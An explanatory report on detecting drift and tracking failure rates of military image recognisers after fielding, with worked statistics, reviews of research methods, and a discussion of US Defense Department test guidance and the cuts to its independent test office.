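Once a unit starts using a recogniser, it can examine the images that arrive instead of relying on a forecast of the wartime profile. Engineers call looking for changes in those images, or in the failure rate, drift detection. The images are available at once, but the correct answers needed to measure the failure rate are much harder to get. A crew may soon find out what kind of vehicle it has driven up to, but a vehicle that a drone filmed from 2 kilometres away may be gone before anyone can check.

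### Which correct answers arrive

Armies get some correct answers from battle damage assessment, in which analysts work out what a strike hit. This is often slow, because smoke has to clear and another drone or satellite has to pass over. A burnt-out wreck can also be hard to identify, and the answers are biased towards whatever the unit struck.

Suppose 300 tanks and 700 trucks pass a sensor each month, and the enemy then puts new nets on its tanks.

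| | Before the nets | After the nets |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks labelled "tank" | 240 | 150 |
| Tanks missed | 60 | 150 |
| Trucks labelled "tank" | 35 | 35 |
| Overall failure rate | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| Share of "tank" labels that are correct | 87% | 81% |

If the unit strikes only vehicles labelled "tank", damage assessment can measure only the last row. Out of 50 strikes, analysts would expect to find about 44 tanks before the nets and 41 after. That difference could easily be chance, even though the failure rate has nearly doubled.

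*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related problem with self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, this does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad also warn that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A useful log for a recogniser would therefore include the image, the conditions, the model version and whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm.

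A unit can avoid the bias towards struck vehicles by choosing images at random from everything the sensor recorded, including scenes in which the recogniser reported nothing. Analysts would then label that sample, whether or not anyone fired. They will be unable to identify some vehicles, which are probably also harder than average for the recogniser, so the report should count these separately.

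### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images plausibly come from the same profile, without needing the correct answers for them.

1. Take a sample of images from the original test and a sample from the field.
2. Run both through a trained network and keep a short list of numbers for each image, such as the score for each label or the values in one of the network's inner layers.
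3. Measure how much the distribution of those numbers differs between the two samples.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, and raise an alarm if the answer is, say, less than 1%.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to detect shifts in image data. The best-performing method used a trained classifier to reduce the dimensionality of the images, as in step 2, and then applied two-sample tests.

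Large changes can show up quickly. In the running example, snow rises from 2% of demands to 40%. If analysts noted whether each field image showed snow, 20 independent images would probably be enough to detect the change. On average, eight of them would show snow under the new profile, and the chance of seeing three or more under the old profile is less than 1%.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on new images every day, has a 79% chance of giving at least one in a 30-day month when nothing has changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows the same problem for an ordinary confidence bound that analysts recalculate as data accumulate.

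A real shift may also do no harm. If the invented recogniser is used in a war fought entirely in the desert by day, a two-sample test should soon raise an alarm, even though the failure rate will fall from 4.1% to 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found harmless shifts in experiments. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then distorted the digits in several ways. The only distortion that consistently did serious damage was moving a digit within its frame, which arguably looked least harmful to people. They also added three levels of fog to small colour photographs and checked whether a model's set of possible labels still contained the right one. Only the heaviest fog consistently made the sets much less reliable.

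The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. An inflatable tank that looks exactly like a real one changes the correct answer without changing the image, so no comparison of images can detect it. Step 2 can also hide a change. If the network gives a netted tank the same inner values as a truck, the field sample will seem to contain a few more trucks. A harmful change may affect only a few images. If 3% of vehicles have a new net that always defeats the recogniser, the recogniser's failure rate rises from 4.1% to about 7%, but a sample of 100 images will contain only about three of those vehicles.

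### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Because the effects of shifts vary so much, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled images. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites many of these methods, including one by Garg and colleagues (2022) and agreement-on-the-line (2022).

Garg and colleagues use a confidence threshold to estimate how often a recogniser fails in the field. Suppose it fails on 4% of labelled test images. Analysts set the threshold so that 4% of those images score below it, say at 0.62. If 16% of field images score below 0.62, they estimate that the recogniser now fails on 16%. This works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. The program in the Air Force trial of 2021 was highly confident in mostly wrong answers, so a method that relied on its confidence could easily have missed the problem.

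Agreement-on-the-line uses several networks. On many data sets, networks that are more accurate under old conditions are also more accurate under new ones, and their scores lie close to a straight line. The share of images on which two networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of test images and 75% of field images, and another pair on 80% and 60%. The line through these points loses 1.5 points in the field for every point lost in the test. A recogniser with 96% accuracy in the test should then score about 84% in the field. (Researchers stretch the scale near 0% and 100% before they draw the line.)

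The radar experiments on ATRNet-STAR show how this can fail. ConvNeXt beat VGG16 on the random split but did worse in new places, so a line predicting that networks with higher scores on the random split would also score higher in new places would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Networks trained on the same images can also learn the same mistakes and then agree on wrong answers.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model they evaluate, and adds guidance from a large general-purpose model. That may help with camouflage that the general model recognises, but not with a decoy that fools both models. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods commonly assume the link between input and correct answer has not changed, and that researchers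 have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, the population and the quality of the data can change together, for example when a unit moves to a new valley and its camera lens gets dirty on the way.

These estimates can also be too rough for the decision at hand. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most errors of its better method stayed below 0.1, even as the detector's outputs shifted. That is a good result for a method without labels, but an error of 10 percentage points could make a 14% failure rate look like 4%. No refinement can remove the need for some labels because, as Ben-David and colleagues argue, two worlds can have identical images but opposite correct answers.

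### Tracking the failure rate with a few labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas track the failure rate directly. Their method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs the correct answers for some cases. Those answers may arrive late.

1. Calculate an upper bound on the old failure rate from the original test.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase that users will accept.
3. After each new labelled demand, recalculate a lower bound on the failure rate in the field.
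4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound in step 3 is looser than an ordinary one because it has to hold at every sample size, not just at one chosen in advance. Analysts can therefore check it as often as they like. If they set the total risk of error at 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

An older method, Wald's sequential test, is faster but requires two exact failure rates to compare. Suppose the old rate is 4% and analysts want to detect a rise to 16%. A failure is four times as likely under the higher rate, so each failure adds ln(0.16/0.04) = 1.39 to a running total. Each success adds ln(0.84/0.96) = −0.13. The analysts raise an alarm when the total reaches ln(20) ≈ 3.0, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 in 20. If the true rate is now 16%, the total grows on average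 by

0.16 × 1.39 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.11

per demand, and it reaches 3.0 after about

3.0 / 0.11 ≈ 27

labelled demands. The true average is slightly above 30, because the last failure usually takes the total past 3.0. Five failures among the first 34 demands would be enough.

An alarm that needs 30 labelled demands can take weeks, depending on how many vehicles analysts label and how soon the labels arrive. If 100 vehicles pass each day, analysts label two of them, and each label takes ten days to arrive, the alarm comes after about 25 days. By then the recogniser will have failed on about 400 vehicles instead of 100. The labelled demands also have to be independent, so 30 frames of one convoy would not count as 30 demands.

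Smaller rises take much longer to detect. A rise from 4% to 6% would take nearly 700 labelled demands by the same method. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is shorter when the failure rate has risen more.

The calculation above assumes that the rate rose just as the tracking began. If the rate stays at 4% for a few months first, the total sinks far below zero and takes a long time to climb back once the rate rises. Analysts can fix this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, which is equivalent to starting a new test at every demand, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe. However, such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. To average at least 1,000 labelled demands between false alarms, the analysts need to raise the threshold from 3.0 to ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, and detection then takes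 about 60 demands.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method has the same weakness when conditions drift, because it then tracks the average failure rate since deployment. Suppose the users' limit is 9%. After 1,000 demands with a 4% failure rate, the rate would have to rise to 16% and stay there for more than 700 further demands before even the true average exceeded 9%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by adding unlabelled images. A second model guesses the correct answers, and a few true labels are used to correct the bias in its guesses. Suppose the recogniser disagrees with the second model on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled images. On 50 labelled images, it disagrees with the second model on 10% and with the true labels on 16%. The second model's guesses therefore understate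 the recogniser's error rate by 6 percentage points on the labelled images, and adding this to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18%.

They tested the method on small photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600.

| Method | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Labelled and unlabelled images | About step 760 |
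| Labelled images only | About step 800 |
| Unlabelled images only | None during the experiment |

The unlabelled images cut the delay by about a fifth, from 200 steps to 160. This gain is useful but modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly high 25% risk of a false alarm. In another experiment, with a language model that answered questions, alarms came earlier when the second model was more accurate. An army might struggle to find a second model that is accurate in conditions where the first has just failed.

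### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on whether the inputs have changed, the failure rate has risen, or both.

| Inputs changed? | Failure rate rose? | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The war moves to open desert | Keep using the recogniser and recalculate its expected failure rate for the new mix |
| Yes | Yes | Snow falls | Stop relying on it in snow, test more there, then retrain |
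| No | Yes | The enemy puts out inflatable tanks | Require another sensor or a human check before any strike |

The quickest response is to narrow the permitted use, which a commander can order the same day. But in the running example, a unit that stops using the recogniser in snow loses it for 40% of demands. Commanders also need to know which condition is causing the failures. Analysts may be able to identify it at once if they recorded the weather, netting and time of day for each labelled failure.

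Retesting makes sense if the old test had few demands in the condition that has become common. If it had plenty, and the failure rate in that condition has not changed, analysts can reweight the old results instead. Retraining takes longest and may be the only real fix for a new kind of camouflage, but it produces a new model that needs its own test.

### Project Maven's first months in the field

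Project Maven shows how slow retraining can be when data have to travel. According to Trajectory Magazine, after six months of research and development, the team deployed its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to find objects in video from ScanEagle drones. The team planned to refine the algorithm over the next few months as testing continued and to send it to more special operations units.

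According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the team sent software engineers to work beside the users and make changes on the spot, an approach it called "field to learn". The first users, from a naval special warfare group, were not impressed by the algorithms but saw their potential. Only about half of the detections were accurate. Attempts to retrain the algorithms at remote bases also went badly, partly because the software did not work well with older systems. The team brought in a commercial company to supply a better interface.

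Moving the data was an even larger obstacle. Engineers bought hard drives, posted them to units and asked for the units' best video. The drives went to Tampa, Florida, where staff copied the video to one system, selected useful parts, copied those to another system for labelling, and put the results back on drives for a laboratory. At any time, 50 or more drives were in transit or in use. Asking for the best video is a reasonable way to collect training data, but it would not give testers a random sample of demands.

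The article says the algorithms later became more accurate and useful, but it gives no figure. One of its two authors, General Richard Clarke, commanded the special operations forces that were using them, so he knew the project well but was not a neutral judge.

Ukraine seems to collect data much faster, judging by its defence minister's account of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. An army with that much data can spare some of it for testing. Setting aside 1,000 of 30,000 flights, chosen at random, would reduce the training data by about 3% and provide a recent test set for each new model. The army should set aside whole flights, because frames from the same flight are too similar to divide between training and testing.

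### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Suppose analysts label 50 random demands a week and the recogniser fails on 4% of them. If developers leave the model alone for a year, the analysts will have 104 failures in 2,600 demands, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 4.7%. If developers replace the model every two weeks, the analysts will do the same amount of labelling, but each version will have only about 4 failures in 100 demands, and the bound will never fall much below 9%.

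Testers can recover some of the old evidence by running the new model on stored images and counting its failures, as long as developers did not train it on those images. But developers will want to train on the images the old model got wrong, and each one they use is no longer a fair test. Testers also cannot learn from stored images how crews will react to the new model's mistakes, or how a drone it steers will behave.

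According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this rule arguably too harsh, because a small change seldom ruins a system and its past record is still relevant. They propose combining the old record with a stated level of confidence that the new system is "no worse than" the old one.

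For a recogniser, testers can check part of that claim by running both models on the same images. Suppose the old model fails on 41 of 1,000 images and the new one on 35. These totals don't show that the new model corrected 18 old failures and introduced 12 new ones. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 18% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the new model is better overall, and even weaker evidence that it is better in any single condition.

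### Carrying some confidence forward

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) offer a more formal way to use a good record. They start from the common practice of putting a few vehicles into service and adding more if nothing goes wrong, and ask how much future operation a given amount of safe operation can justify.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before deployment, that a system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it has such a fault, it would have survived its past operation with some unknown probability s. The chance that it also survives k times as much future operation is then at least the lowest value of

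(0.9 + 0.1 × s^(k + 1)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × s)

for any s between 0 and 1. A high s means that the fault rarely matters, while a low s means that it would probably have shown itself already. The worst case lies in between. For k = 5 it is at s ≈ 0.69, where the formula gives 94%. So after one year without a mishap, the engineers can be 94% confident of five more, if the amount of use each year stays the same.

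The result depends heavily on prior confidence. To be 95% confident over future operation five times as long as past operation, engineers need to start with 92% confidence that the system is free of such faults. They need 82% for an equal amount of future operation and 50% for a fifth as much. A growing fleet also reaches these limits sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the fleet accumulates five times its past operation in only 1.45 times the past calendar time, so one safe year supports about a year and a half. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies an earlier version of the argument to airliners, with flight tests supporting the first six months of service and those six months supporting the next.

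The argument has several premises:

- there are good reasons, before deployment, to think the system is free of dangerous faults or very nearly so;
- no mishap has occurred;
- the system does not change;
- future demands have the same distribution as past ones and are close to independent.

Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, and say that a single mishap would completely undermine confidence under their method. Engineers therefore cannot use the method on a recogniser that mislabels 4% of vehicles if every wrong label counts as a mishap. It is better suited to a simple device around the recogniser, such as one that blocks any weapon release inside a protected area. Engineers could plausibly be 90% sure that such a device has no dangerous fault, and they would have little reason to change it each time they retrain the recogniser.

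If the system changes, Bishop and colleagues suggest showing that the change did not make it less safe, so that the old record, if wrong, understates the system's safety. They add that with machine learning, one cannot assume that a repair will reduce the failure rate, which might go up and down from one version to the next.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence an old record provides when the system stays the same but the season changes. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer, and difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it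 to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

Even this modest credit depends on moving from harder conditions to easier ones. An army usually moves the other way, from a test range to a war with an enemy who is trying to make the recogniser fail. In some cases it could argue that the new conditions are no worse, such as when a unit leaves a snowy front for a desert where the enemy has no new equipment. A unit going from the desert into snow cannot make this argument and needs new labelled demands from the snow.

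## What official test guidance requires

A unit that moves from the desert into snow can get new labelled demands only if someone has planned and paid for the test. In the United States, Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, assigns many of these duties for systems that contain AI. It covers operational tests and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests examine how well a weapon destroys its target and how well equipment survives an attack.

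The manual focuses on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Department plans to add both when their test procedures are more mature. If a drone learned to steer by trial and error, the manual would cover its recogniser but not its steering.

The table summarizes the manual's guidance on five questions about representative testing. The manual uses "must" and "will" for requirements, "should" for advice and "may" for options.

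| Question | Answer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Must test data represent operational use? | Yes for the independent test set, which testers keep from developers. For the other data sets it is only advice | "will" for the independent set, "should" for the others |
| Who decides that they do? | The operational test agency, which defines what makes a test adequate | "must" |
| Must anyone state how often each condition occurs? | No | None |
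| Must testers report results by condition? | They have to justify their view of performance across the whole range of use, in no set format | "must" |
| What triggers a retest? | Criteria that the programme manager writes | "must" |

### Where the test data come from

Testers will build the independent test set from existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use. This makes it harder to choose scenarios that suit a particular recogniser. But the test then depends on the planners' forecast of the war, and the Stryker's planners forecast nearly the reverse of the actual mix of roads. A planning scenario may also omit how often each condition occurs, as with the reference mission for the Navy's patrol aircraft.

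The independent set may contain real data, synthetic data or both, so a set made entirely of computer-generated images would comply. A recogniser that does well on such a set has shown only that it can handle simulated snow, for example, not real snow. The test plan must at least state which data are real and which are synthetic.

Under the manual, testing "may include" enlarging the independent set over time to cover more of the operational space. Because this is optional, a test team could use the same images for years. But the programme's test strategy must describe how the team will maintain the set, which gives a reviewer a chance to object.

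### How close a match is close enough

Each Service designates an operational test agency to run these tests, and that agency must define criteria for an adequate test. The manual suggests comparing the test data with the training data, to see how varied the test is, and with the operational environment, for example by checking whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test.

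The manual doesn't set an acceptable score for either, and the choice of measure can matter a great deal. In the running example, all four wartime conditions occurred in the test, so a measure based on presence or absence gives a match of 100%. A measure based on shares gives

10% + 20% + 13% + 2% = 45%

which adds up, for each condition, the smaller of its shares in the test and in the war. An agency could use either measure and follow the manual.

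A fixed threshold would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the Department required a 90% match by share. Moving 10% of demands from desert to snow would still meet that requirement, but it would raise the recogniser's failure rate from 4.1% to 6.9%, above its upper bound of 5.3%. If the recogniser failed equally often everywhere, even a 45% match would do no harm. There is a good case for letting each agency set its own threshold, but it would be safer if the agency also had to give the buyer the threshold and the expected shares before the test. Before a war, the agency can only compare the test with a forecast.

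### Who approves the test

The agency that runs the test also defines what counts as adequate, but it shares control of the data. The programme manager must set up a "trusted agent" with the testers to develop and maintain the test sets, and must give testers access to the training data. The working group that plans the tests must include experts in AI or autonomy, but the manual does not require it to include anyone who has recently fought in the expected conditions.

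DOT&E reviews and approves the plans for programmes on its oversight list. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved all but one test plan and one master plan that year. It rejected those two because they lacked the money or staff to check the simulations they relied on. It often approved plans with conditions, and one common reason was that a plan did not cover enough of the operating environment, including the Arctic and the tropics. Such a reviewer could well have questioned a recogniser test with 20 vehicles in snow.

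### Frequencies and results by condition

The manual requires a test plan to explain how the test data relate to the training data, and gives coverage of the expected conditions as an example of what to include. A plan can list those conditions without giving the share of each. An OMS/MP could supply the shares for programmes that still have one, but the manual does not mention the OMS/MP.

Testers must also define the "operational space" and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. They could do this with a table of failures and demands for each condition, or with a few paragraphs of argument. The closest requirement to such a table is that every test strategy include a model card, a short document that the manual's glossary defines as giving benchmark results in a variety of relevant conditions.

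A model card for the invented recogniser might list its accuracy in snow as 70%. It would be much more useful if it also gave the count, 6 failures in 20 demands. The manual asks for accuracy, precision and recall but not for counts or bounds by condition. (For the final test report it refers to two more general documents, which could add requirements of their own.)

### What triggers a retest

The programme manager must write the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or environment, and must list the measures testers will need to repeat as sensors and threats change. Testers must also "enable timely detection of data drift". The previous section described several methods for doing this.

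None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. One manager might require a retest whenever the unit moves to a new theatre, but that rule would not trigger a retest if snow fell in the old theatre. Another might require one whenever a condition with fewer than 100 test demands made up more than 10% of a month's demands. In the running example, snow had 20 test demands and made up 40% of wartime demands, so this rule would trigger a retest in the first month. Both rules seem to satisfy the manual. A retest takes time and money, which gives the programme's manager a reason to prefer the looser rule.

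The manual leaves "timely" undefined too. An alarm that takes weeks, as in the earlier example, can come after hundreds of wrong labels.

Testers must support safeguards for systems in the field, such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if a new model is faulty, but the earlier version will probably do no better if the enemy has repainted its vehicles.

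### Guidance for developmental testers

The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 advises government teams that test AI during development. It acknowledges that teams struggle to generalise from particular tests because models react to small changes in their input, depend on their training data in complicated ways and are hard to inspect. Frequent changes to the system make generalising harder, because the results may describe a version that no longer exists.

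Their main remedy is to involve testers much earlier, while others are still writing the requirements and the concept of employment, which describes how a unit will use the system. This is a sensible time to settle the operational profile, because a requirement such as "recognise 95% of vehicles in the operational environment" can't be tested until someone specifies the environment. Changing it to "recognise 95% of vehicles when 40% of them are in snow" makes it testable and forces the people who want the system to commit to a forecast of the conditions it will face.

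The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has some property. They could help verify a simple device that blocks weapon release inside a protected area. They are less useful for recognizing a tank in snow, because nobody has mathematically defined what one looks like.

The manual makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI, and the guidebook has a section on that office's test frameworks. If a system falls under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the manual also requires its test plan to satisfy that directive.

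On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense office behind the guidebook describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

### The test office after the cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter of 12 August 2026, quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, that Congress did so because M-16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. DOT&E reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so the officials who buy a weapon do not control what the office reports.

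On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order reduced authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, and that Hegseth expected it to save $300 million a year. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts.

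The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost four, and the office had also lost the contractors who used to help.

GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how deeply and how widely the office can oversee programmes. When work stopped on one support contract, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. Some staff told GAO that they now cover programmes outside their background and that the office is short of expertise in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that troops are more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings, but it did not identify a case of this.

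### What the latest annual report says about AI

The contents list of DOT&E's March 2026 annual report has no chapter on AI, and the introduction and resources chapter mention it only briefly. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on staff and ranges, is the most specific. It states that the Department needs people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. DOT&E also plans to study what expertise the recent cuts have removed.

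The same chapter calls for ground targets with realistic camouflage and decoys, and for simulated ranges to test autonomous systems. Both would help test recognisers, although the targets are meant mainly for air-defence tests.

The shortage predates the cuts. In its previous annual report, DOT&E warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025). DOT&E hoped then that several new test manuals would help. In the 2026 report, it promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. Anyone planning a test in late 2026 should therefore check whether the overhaul has changed DoD Manual 5000.101.

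In the report, which covers all kinds of weapon, DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. It found 4 of 11 systems operationally effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The lower figure may not reflect a decline, because four successes in 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%, and the systems due for a report in any one year are not a random sample.

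Outsiders may find it harder to follow such results because DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Warren and Norcross object that the office exists partly to inform the public about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an article from Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon's reason is that enemies could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports into a map of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for a table of failure rates by condition, but it is a weaker reason to withhold whether a test was adequate.

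### Testing before fielding or learning from use

Hegseth is the most prominent advocate of fielding weapons sooner. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more purchases that turn out badly if troops get the equipment they need sooner.

The argument is particularly strong for machine learning. Testers cannot reproduce the conditions of a war that has not happened, and no test before 2026 would have included the striped paint used that year. If a recogniser spends two years in testing, the enemy may also have modified the vehicles in its training images by the time it is fielded. Even DOT&E accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible.

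Senator Jack Reed called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging". He, Warren and Norcross want strong independent testing before troops depend on a weapon. Their best argument is that without it, soldiers discover a weapon's failures in combat, as they did with the M-16. Many of those failures are foreseeable. Suppose the Army wants results from 300 vehicles in snow for the hypothetical recogniser and still needs 280 of them. At a failure rate of 30%, it should expect about 84 wrong labels while it collects those results. On a range, the errors would only mislabel parked vehicles, but in a war some could lead to strikes on the wrong target.

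The two sides disagree less about conditions that nobody could have tested. The Army has to learn about those from use, and the main concern is how much harm a wrong label does in the meantime. Early use may be quite safe if an analyst checks every label against other evidence, but it is not safe if a missile homes in on whatever the recogniser labels as a tank.

Others want to combine the two approaches. In a separate report, GAO asked the Pentagon to involve testers in acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. GAO wants the repeated tests to support "minimum viable products", early versions with just enough functions to be useful. DOT&E plans to collect data from such versions while units are using them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

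The invented recogniser failed on 12 of 600 vehicles in the desert by day, which gives an upper bound of about 3.2% on its failure rate, so a commander might allow its use there at once. In snow, where the upper bound is 51%, the commander could require a human to check every label until more results came in.

This works only if someone enforces the limits and collects the correct answers. Early fielding does not produce the evidence by itself. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations for fiscal 2025, DOT&E had too little data from early fielding and early tests to give a full verdict. An army that tests less beforehand needs more testers afterwards, but the Pentagon has made cuts to DOT&E, which would check their work. As of February 2026, according to Military Times, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the fast "middle tier" route. Its staff fear that the Services could use the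 route to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.
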